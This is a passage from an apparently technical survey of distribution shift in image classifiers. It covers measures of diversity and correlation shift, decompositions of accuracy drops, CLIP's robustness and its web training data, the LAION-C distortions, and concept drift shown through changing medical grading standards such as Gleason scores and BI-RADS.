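| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The value for Camelyon17 is above 1, which Ye and colleagues prove is the maximum, and its standard error covers most of the possible range. The value fits the view that a new hospital mainly changes how images look, but it's too imprecise to support it strongly. The density estimates can produce larger errors, as when they repeated the measurement on PACS with other networks and one diversity estimate was 2.68.

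ImageNet-R has a surprisingly low diversity shift of 0.06, compared with 0.81 for PACS, even though its pictures differ from ImageNet's in style, as the domains of PACS differ from each other. One possible reason is that ImageNet contains a few renditions despite its rules against them. A style that is very rare in training but not absent doesn't count as new under this definition, even though a network may have learned almost nothing about it. Eight numbers may also be too few to describe the styles and objects of 200 classes.

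ImageNetV2's correlation shift of 0.49 is harder to believe. It is close to the value for ColoredMNIST, where the link between colour and class reverses, yet ImageNetV2 was built by carefully repeating ImageNet's procedure. Ye and colleagues take the number as a clue to why networks do worse on ImageNetV2. But the formula needs a separate density for each class, and ImageNetV2 has only ten pictures per class. Estimates from so few pictures are noisy, and because the formula takes an absolute value, noise in either direction becomes apparent shift. The data without a shift did score zero, but two samples of ImageNet with ten pictures per class each would be a fairer control.

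ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its creators chose because a network misclassified them, and it shows almost no shift on either measure. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of the two shifts doesn't indicate how difficult a data set is.

The two assumptions also limit what the method can measure. Step 1 makes all classes equally common, which removes any label shift before the measurement begins. Concept shift remains, but the method counts it as correlation shift. If a user narrows "cow" to dairy breeds and 5% of the pictures need a new label, correlation shift is ½ × 0.05 × 2 = 0.05, ignoring the small effect of rebalancing the classes. It would also be 0.05 if the share of animals on their usual ground fell from 90% to 85%, even though no pictures would need new labels.

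### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A different approach starts from the classifier's mistakes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, ask how much of a drop in accuracy comes from new inputs and how much from new label probabilities. They compare label probabilities only where the two data sets overlap. For this they define a shared distribution that is high where both input distributions are high:

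$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $R_p(x)$ be the classifier's expected error on input $x$ with the training label probabilities, and $R_q(x)$ the same with the test label probabilities. The increase in error then has three parts:

$$E_q[R_q]-E_p[R_p] = \big(E_s[R_p]-E_p[R_p]\big) + E_s[R_q-R_p] + \big(E_q[R_q]-E_s[R_q]\big)$$

The first part is large if the inputs that both sets share are harder than the average training input. The second part measures the effect of changing the label probabilities while the inputs stay fixed. The third part is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that are common in the test data but rare or absent in the training data.

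The classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by the ground alone has an error that rises from 10% to 50%. If $x$ is the whole picture, the three parts of this increase are 10.6, 0 and 29.4 points. If $x$ is only the background, they are 0, 40 and 0. As the definitions imply, the same 40 points count as covariate shift in the first case and concept shift in the second.

Cai and colleagues estimate the parts by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. They weight each training example by how closely it resembles the test data, and each test example by how closely it resembles the training data, then average the weighted errors. This requires labelled test data, though less than training a new model would.

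They first tested the method on census data, predicting who has a job. In one test, they left education out of the inputs, so that people with the same recorded details had different chances of employment in West Virginia and Maryland. In another, they trained only on people aged 25 or younger. They then applied the method to FMoW, the satellite image dataset in WILDS, using a network's features as $x$.

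| Training and test data | Harder shared inputs | Changed label probabilities | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| FMoW, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| FMoW, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The figures in the table are percentage points of lost accuracy. The census rows match how the team built the shifts, and remedies based on those rows worked. Adding education as a variable raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80% where young people were overrepresented, and adding new data from all ages raised it from 66% to 73% where older people were missing.

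The FMoW rows show how much the answer depends on the features. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network features that don't reveal whether a picture comes from the training or the test data. It reduced the loss from changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the network was no better on the test data. The loss from changed label probabilities rose from about zero to 5.3 points, even though the satellite images and their labels were the same in both rows. This rise is nearly unavoidable, because if two sets have the same distribution of features and accuracy still falls, the labels that go with those features must differ.

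For the standard network, the middle figure is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.40. This suggests that places that the network represents similarly mostly kept their labels, which is consistent with the results of training on a mix of old and new FMoW images. The figure covers only the overlap, so it doesn't show whether new kinds of building follow the old labelling rule.

The classifier that separates training from test inputs can bias the result. If it is too weak to tell them apart, all inputs seem shared and the whole drop is attributed to the middle part. If it separates them perfectly, no shared inputs remain to compare, and Cai and colleagues say that the decomposition is then invalid. A network can probably tell most drawings from photographs, so the method would have few shared inputs to compare on ImageNet-R. The method also needs a score that averages over examples, which excludes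 the official scores for iWildCam (macro F1) and FMoW (accuracy in the worst region).

### Missing information in tables and pictures

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five collections of tabular data. The tasks include predicting income, health insurance, the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The team examined 169 pairs of training and test sources, such as two US states, between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed label probabilities caused most of the drop in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87% according to its main analysis.

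| Change of source | Drop in points | Share due to changed label probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health insurance in New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case as an example of covariate shift, while the others are natural. The 169 pairs include only large drops, so they don't show how common such changes are among all changes of source. In several older benchmarks, the team trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well there as a model fitted to the smallest group.

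The probable cause is missing information. Between California and Puerto Rico, the largest changes affected educated people in fields such as business and education, and the team suspected that language mattered. Adding a column for English proficiency cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. Chen and Xia similarly found, in data on 180 enzyme families, that concept shift was the main reason models failed on new families.

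Liu and colleagues expect less of this with images, because the pixels usually contain most of what determines the label. They didn't test that expectation, but it fits most of the photographs in the five benchmarks. PovertyMap is an exception, because its satellite images don't show household assets, much as the census table didn't include language.

The tabular results also suggest an indirect check, which is how closely the accuracies of many models on the old and new data follow a straight line. Liu and colleagues found that a line explained 84% of the variation for younger and older people, where covariate shift dominated, but only 19% for California and Puerto Rico. The accuracies of networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 do fall close to a line, which is weak evidence against large concept shift there. The evidence is weak because the accuracies would also stay close to a line if concept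 shift hurt all networks about equally.

### Do different shifts need different methods?

To be useful as a diagnosis, a type of shift should help predict which training methods work. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* with 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models. They used four data sets of simple shapes and objects, plus Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and chose one attribute of each, such as the colour, the hospital or the camera's location. They selected which pictures the models trained on to create three shifts: spurious correlation, low-data drift (some values of the attribute are rare in training) and unseen data shift (some values are missing). These resemble three of the components that Yang and colleagues defined.

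In the test data, all combinations of class and attribute are equally common. Wiles and colleagues assume that pictures with a given class and attributes look the same in training and testing, so only the frequencies of the combinations change. This isolates the effect of those frequencies but leaves out changes in labelling.

The most consistent method for spurious correlation was CycleGAN, which learns to change an attribute of a picture, for instance turning a red square blue. For low-data drift, it was pretraining on ImageNet. Both methods helped with both shifts, as did simple random changes to the training pictures. Most methods designed for new domains also helped somewhat with low-data drift. The best method still varied between data sets and attributes, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to choose one in advance. Knowing the type of shift therefore helps only somewhat in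 predicting which method will work.

Ye and colleagues draw a sharper contrast by comparing standard training with 15 specialized methods on four data sets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method earned a point for each data set on which it beat standard training by more than the standard error of standard training's accuracy, and lost a point for each on which it fell short by more than that.

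| Method | Score on diversity shift | Score on correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| Standard training | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

None of the 15 methods beat standard training on both groups. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new methods on both kinds of shift. The advice is sensible, but the scores are weaker evidence for a trade-off than they look. On PACS, the standard error for standard training rounds to zero, so SagNet gained a point for being 0.1 percentage points more accurate. On Camelyon17, standard training left little room for improvement because it reached 94.7% accuracy in this comparison, against 70.3% in WILDS.

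On the datasets with correlation shift, VREx and GroupDRO each earned their only point on ColoredMNIST. Standard training got 29.9% right there, worse than guessing between the two classes, because it relied on colours whose link to the classes had reversed. VREx reached 56.3%. MMD, supposedly a method for diversity shift, reached 50.7%, a far larger gain than GroupDRO's 2.6 percentage points. MMD's overall score was negative because its accuracy was a few percentage points below standard training's on two sets of real photographs, where none of the 15 methods beat standard training by a wide margin.

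Ye and colleagues also tried three methods on ImageNetV2, which they had measured as mostly correlation shift. All three scored below standard training, which got 32.4%, compared with 31.9% for CORAL, 31.0% for SagNet and 28.3% for RSC. The team had expected this, since the three methods had done relatively well on diversity shift. But they tried no method suited to correlation shift, because those need several training domains and ImageNet has no standard division into domains. All four networks were also less accurate than AlexNet, which gets 44% on ImageNetV2. Their scores on ImageNet itself are missing, so RSC may only have scored lower because it had learned to recognize fewer objects in the first place.

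## How web-scale training data change the shift being tested

Most of the measurements so far compare a test set with ImageNet, because the networks were trained on it. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images instead. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions, so changing the training data changes the shift even if the test images stay the same.

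Drawings are the clearest case. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort pictures into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. They ran them on ImageNet's training set and on LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned web pictures. A strict setting counts only pictures classified with very high confidence, so its counts are rough lower bounds.

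| Training set | Renditions, strict setting | Renditions, normal setting | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4% (about 5,000) | 1.2% (about 15,000) | 85 to 250 |
| LAION-200M | 7.9% (about 16 million) | 13.9% (about 28 million) | 7 to 13 |

The last column is the weight each rendition would need to turn the training set into a test set of only renditions. For a model trained on LAION, ImageNet-R consists entirely of a group that was a minority in training, which is subpopulation shift. For a model trained on ImageNet, the same reweighting would rely on 5 to 15 renditions per class, so in practice the shift is close to domain generalization. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained ResNet-50s on only the natural pictures in ImageNet, accuracy on renditions did not change significantly, so the networks had apparently learned almost nothing about the style from ImageNet's few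 renditions.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

A model that is better at ordinary photographs usually does better on shifted ones too. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = acc_{shifted}(f) - \beta(acc_{ordinary}(f))$$

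The baseline $\beta$ comes from 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet. The team converted each accuracy $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$, fitted a straight line and converted its predictions back to accuracies. Without the conversion, the line can give impossible values. For ImageNetV2, it predicts −9% accuracy for a network that gets 10% right on ImageNet.

*Accuracy on the Line* uses $\Phi^{-1}$ for the conversion, as in the difficulty model for ImageNetV2, and finds that the fit varies widely between data sets. A line explains 99.6% of the variation among 219 networks on ImageNetV2 and 98% among 162 networks on FMoW, but only 54% on iWildCam for networks trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, no line fits. Networks that were 95% accurate on tissue from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Effective robustness means little on Camelyon17,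 because accuracy at the training hospitals barely predicts accuracy at the new one.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 2020, many of them specially trained for robustness, and few were more accurate on new photographs than the line predicted. Robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). More data helped some models a little. An EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted 8.6, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same pictures did slightly worse than the line predicted.

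ImageNet-R was different. Models with extra data, which may have included art, beat the line there by up to 29.1 points.

The amount of data doesn't explain these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the full set, accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the line relating accuracy on the shifted test sets to accuracy on ImageNet.

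### How extra data can move a model off the line

*Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple model of why the lines exist and how other training data could break them. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and that the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. If $\theta$ has length 1, its accuracy is

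$$acc = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Now let the shift change the mean to $\alpha\mu + \kappa u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{shifted}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ordinary}) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top u$$

The first term gives the line. The second is the classifier's departure from it, which depends on how closely $\theta$ aligns with $u$, the direction of the shift. Training only on the original data provides no information about $u$, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the second term is close to zero for every classifier trained this way.

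If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$ and $\kappa/(\gamma\sigma) = 1$, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy should get 81.5% under the shift. If pretraining on other data has tilted $\theta$ towards $u$, so that $\theta^\top u = 0.3$, it gets 88.4% instead, an effective robustness of 6.9 points. Pretraining data that contain no information about $u$ would give it no effective robustness.

Both outcomes occur in WILDS. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on FMoW follow the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they follow a different one. In a conjecture that fits the model, *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new camera traps but are of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

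### CLIP leaves the line

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists for each picture and its caption similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the benchmark's own labelled pictures.

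*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models shrank the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. One CLIP model scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 50.2% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness, the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy, is about 5.8 points.

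ImageNet isn't the ordinary test set for CLIP, although this comparison treats it as one. CLIP learned from captions, which don't follow ImageNet's labelling conventions. For instance, a picture that ImageNet labels "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck" on Flickr. Huang and colleagues still call ImageNet "in-distribution" in their 2026 study of CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained one CLIP model on LAION-200M and another on the same data plus ImageNet's training set, which made up only 0.6% of the total.

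| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 62.1% | 54.2% | 72.6% | 44.8% |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 44.0% |

The second model is 6.5 points more accurate than the first on ImageNet but about the same on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, so its effective robustness on those two sets is lower. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy is higher, but its effective robustness, measured against the same line as above, is 3.7 points, down from 5.4.

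*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) proposes predicting shifted accuracy from several ordinary test sets that together cover the training data of all the models. CLIP's advantage shrinks under this measure. Effective robustness computed from ImageNet accuracy alone is still useful for comparing models with the same training data, but when used to compare CLIP with an ImageNet network, it partly measures how closely ImageNet matches each model's training data.

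### Captions, loss or data?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, captions during training, text prompts during use, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to match pictures with their captions.

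To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures and this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with class labels. When accuracy on the shifted test sets was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both sets fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

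A second experiment still used web images but removed most of the language. The team pretrained a network on 14.8 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the ImageNet line.

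More than a hundred combinations of prompts produced no real gain in robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet images with contrastive losses. Earlier experiments on subsets of ImageNet had already ruled out the size of the training set. Fang and colleagues therefore conclude that the choice of training images is almost the only cause of the models' robustness.

The experiments support this conclusion, though at much lower accuracies than OpenAI's models reach. The best model trained on the recovered captions alone got 31.5% on ImageNet. The experiments also don't show which property of web pictures helps. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, but a diverse collection could help either by teaching a model features that work on unfamiliar pictures or by containing pictures like those in the tests.

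### Removing look-alikes, then whole styles

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second possibility in their 2023 study by removing from LAION-200M the pictures that most resembled a test set. They measured resemblance with CLIP's own features:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
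3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains, together with ImageNet's training set.

The closest remaining training picture to each test picture is then no closer than the closest one in ImageNet's training set. One of the test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes.

| Test set | Pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
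| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Training images that resemble the test images do raise accuracy. CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of sketches that had a near-copy in the training data and 35% of those with no similar picture there. But a new model trained without the look-alikes kept most of the accuracy on sketches. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would get only about 14% of the sketches right, 30 points less than the new model.

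However, this method leaves most of the test set's style in the training data. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, it removes similar sketches of dogs but can leave many sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a version of the data filtered for all six of their test sets.

In 2024 they therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They used the strict setting of their classifiers to extract 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M, and trained CLIP from scratch on sets of equal size. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R.

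| 57 million training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The gap widened when photographs mislabeled as renditions were removed from the test sets. The accuracy ratio between models trained with and without renditions stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

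The team did not control which objects appeared in each set, so removing drawings may also have removed classes that appear mostly as drawings on the web. That loss can't explain much of the result, since accuracy on photographs of similar classes stayed the same.

Together the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs the style in its training data but doesn't need close matches to the test pictures. It can apparently combine what it learned about dogs with what it learned about sketches. The distinction between unseen values and removed correlations doesn't cover this case, in which the style and the class both occur in training but never together. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP needs a variety of domains in training to do this. Even then it can fail, and it sometimes does worse on a new pairing of class and domain than on a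 domain that was absent from training.

The results for renditions don't hold for the new photographs in ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, where the model trained only on natural pictures had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Varied photographs may have taught it features that work in unfamiliar rooms and poses, or LAION may already contain many such rooms and poses. Testing this would require removing every photograph with an unusual viewpoint or background from the training data, and those are much harder to define than drawings.

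### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

The same problem affects ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of its corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They built LAION-C from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
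- Glitched shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels sideways.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other pictures.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels. The test uses 273 ImageNet pictures for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of about 131,000 distorted pictures.

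Part of the argument for the new set is that models are less accurate on it than on ImageNet-C. That is weak evidence of a larger shift, because covering up an object makes it harder to recognize regardless of the training data. A fine-tuning experiment provides stronger evidence. Training a large CLIP-based model on pictures with these distortions raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic. The distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the class, so many of the earlier errors came from the model's unfamiliarity with the distortions.

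Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
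| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Averaged over all six, the best single model scored 67.5% and the best people 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

Models beat people by a wide margin only on distortions that cover the object or change its brightness. At the highest level of the Stickers distortion, patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models guess the class from what remains of the background. If so, the advantage would disappear on pictures with unusual backgrounds. Models and people also made different mistakes, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model recognizes objects in the same way as people but more accurately.

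The mere presence of a corruption in the training data doesn't make a model robust to it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. The edits changed the models' features considerably and lowered accuracy on tasks that used those features.

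### When the training data are secret

The removal experiments were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI never released CLIP's full training set, so nobody outside the company can calculate how common drawings or blurred pictures were in it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ImageNet-R's styles are new to CLIP, and the same was true of the network pretrained on Instagram.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) used YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied part of CLIP's data, as a stand-in for the full training set and found pictures similar to those in the natural shift test sets. A match in this part of the data proves overlap, but a search that found none would reveal little about the rest.

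Replacing the secret data with a similar public collection is riskier. OpenAI's CLIP and a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M score almost the same on ImageNet, 63.4% and 62.9%. But the LAION model is 7 points better on ImageNet-Sketch, while OpenAI's is 10 points better on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The two collections probably differ in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reflect.

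Using photographs taken after training ended avoids only part of the problem, because the training data can't contain those photographs but may contain thousands like them. A new distortion is safer because its designer can choose one that hardly exists on the web, as Li and colleagues tried to do. It also allows a direct comparison, since researchers can test a model on the same photograph with and without the distortion.

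When a model's training data are secret, low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that fails on correctly labelled drawings will probably fail on similar drawings in use, whether or not it saw any in training. Success predicts performance on similar drawings about as reliably, but it is no evidence that the model will cope with a style absent from its training data.

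## Concept drift: when the correct label changes

Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in $p(y|x)$ over time. When a medical society redefines a disease grade, or a website changes what it allows, some pictures need a new label although their pixels are the same. A larger training set can help a model handle drawings or blurred pictures, but it can't include labelling rules that haven't been written yet.

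Many researchers use "concept drift" more loosely. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, then separates "real drift", a change in $p(y|x)$, from "virtual drift", a change in $p(x)$.

In one, the objects change. Phones in 2004 had keys, and phones in 2014 were mostly screen. A clear picture of either would be labeled "phone" in any year, so this is covariate shift, where $p(x|y)$ and $p(x)$ change while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026) makes the same point about weather, which doesn't change what a car is.

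In another case, the labeling rule changes. If a user decides that phones now count as cameras, the same picture of a phone needs a different label, so $p(y|x)$ has changed.

The remaining event is a change in context that the picture doesn't show, such as the website where someone posts it. For example, a family site might block a medical photograph that a medical school's site allows, while both use the same classifier. If a larger share of such photographs starts coming from the family site, $p(y|x)$ changes even though both sites keep the same rules, as with the two groups of users who disagreed about beef cattle. If the classifier also receives the name of the site, each combination of picture and site keeps its label, and only covariate shift remains.

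Changes in class frequencies fit poorly into the division between real and virtual drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) counts them as virtual drift, while *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that they can change $p(y|x)$, as they do for ambiguous images.

### One classifier under two rules

A simple calculation shows how much a change of rule must cost. Let the pictures and their frequencies stay fixed, and let the old rule $f$ and the new rule $g$ each give every picture one correct label. The rules disagree on a share $\delta$ of the pictures. A classifier $h$ sees only the picture, so it gives the same answer whichever rule is in force. Where the rules disagree, that answer can match at most one of them. For every picture, then,

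$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq f(x)] + \mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq g(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq g(x)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all pictures gives

$$e_f(h) + e_g(h) \ge \delta$$

The classifier's error rates under the two rules add up to at least $\delta$.

With $\delta$ = 10%, a classifier that is perfect under the old rule is wrong on 10% of pictures under the new one. No classifier can get both error rates below 5%. Robustness training can still help a little. If a network gets 4% of pictures wrong under the old rule, all of them pictures on which the rules agree, its error under the new rule is 14%. Better training could remove the 4%, but the other 10% would remain because the network gives the old correct answer on those pictures.

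A classifier that receives the rule as a second input isn't subject to this limit, since it can answer $f(x)$ under one rule and $g(x)$ under the other. The 10% therefore results from missing information about the rule. Unlabelled pictures can't supply that information, as with the redefined cows. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly restricts detection without labels to cases where $p(x)$ also changes.

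The limit also holds when labels are uncertain, such as when experts disagree. In that case, $\delta$ becomes the average of $\frac12\sum_y|p_{old}(y|x)-p_{new}(y|x)|$ over pictures.

### Grades for the same prostate slides

Medicine has the best records of such changes, because hospitals keep old slides and pathologists sometimes grade them again. The Gleason score describes how abnormal a prostate tumour looks under the microscope, and a higher score means a more dangerous tumour. According to *Grading Evolution and Contemporary Prognostic Biomarkers of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, the system had its first major revision in 2005, and pathologists should no longer use its two lowest patterns on biopsies. *The importance of histopathologic review of biopsies in patients with prostate cancer* reports that one Brazilian hospital adopted the stricter 2005 criteria as soon as they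 appeared, so its records from 2002 to 2012 contain labels assigned under two sets of criteria, with a known date for the switch.

The first three rows below come from a review, *Low‐risk prostate lesions*. The fourth comes from *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients* and the last from *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System*.

| Cases | First grading | Second grading | Changed scores |
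|---|---|---|---|
| 454 biopsies with a score of 6 | 1990–1992 | 2002–2004 | 38% higher, 5% lower |
| 23 biopsies, same two pathologists | 1989–1991 | 2000 | 35% higher, 9% lower |
| 499 surgical specimens | 1985–1995 | Date not reported | 66% higher, 3% lower |
| Surgical specimens from low-risk patients | Older criteria | 2014 criteria | 36% moved up from 6 |
| 333 patients at intermediate or high risk | Original score | 2005 criteria | 17% changed |

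Random disagreement would move scores in both directions, but most of these went up. The second gradings in the first two rows predate the 2005 revision, so pathologists' habits had apparently changed before the written rule did. A different person did the regrading in the first row, so part of the 38% may reflect that person's own habits. The second row avoids this problem but has only 23 biopsies.

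The last two rows also show that $\delta$ depends on the patients as well as the rules. If we take the 17% as $\delta$, no classifier that uses only the slide can average less than 8.5% error across the two sets of grades.

A change of grader can matter as much as a change of criteria. In one study in the same review, ten specialists graded the same 104 cases, and the share they put in the lowest category ranged from 18.5% to 68.4%. A network that perfectly matched one of the two most extreme graders would therefore be wrong on at least 49.9% of the cases according to the other. Agreement was better in the newest and most reliable study of this kind. It also improves with teaching: in another study, 85 pathologists and trainees matched the experts' grades 70.5% of the time before a teaching session and 86.6% after it.

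Some disagreements have a simple structure. Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature babies, and *SmartPlus* attributes experts' differences over one of its signs mainly to different cut-points on a shared scale of abnormal blood vessels. If $s(x)$ is the severity that a picture shows, and a hospital raises its cut-point from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, only the pictures in between change their label:

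$$\delta = \Pr[\tau_1 < s(x) \le \tau_2]$$

A classifier that already estimates severity well needs to learn just one new number.

### Revisions that old labels can and can't absorb

When a labelling standard is revised, some old labels can be converted automatically, but others require looking at the images again. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) compares the 2013 and 2025 editions of BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for breast imaging. The new edition renames "milk of calcium" deposits "layering" and merges "punctate" deposits into "round". A short program could translate these old labels. The new edition also brings back "lobulated" for oval masses with one or more indentations. The 2013 edition counted masses with two or three lobulations as oval, so someone has to re-examine the images labelled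 "oval".

Breast density raises the same difficulty. The 2003 edition of BI-RADS set its categories by the percentage of dense tissue. Since 2013, a breast with less than 50% dense tissue can be classed as "heterogeneously dense" if the dense part could hide a small tumour. Earlier, in 1997, the Mayo Clinic switched to BI-RADS from another density scheme whose categories did not match one to one. *Association between mammographic breast density and histologic features of benign breast disease* explains that researchers could not keep the four levels when combining records from before and after the switch.

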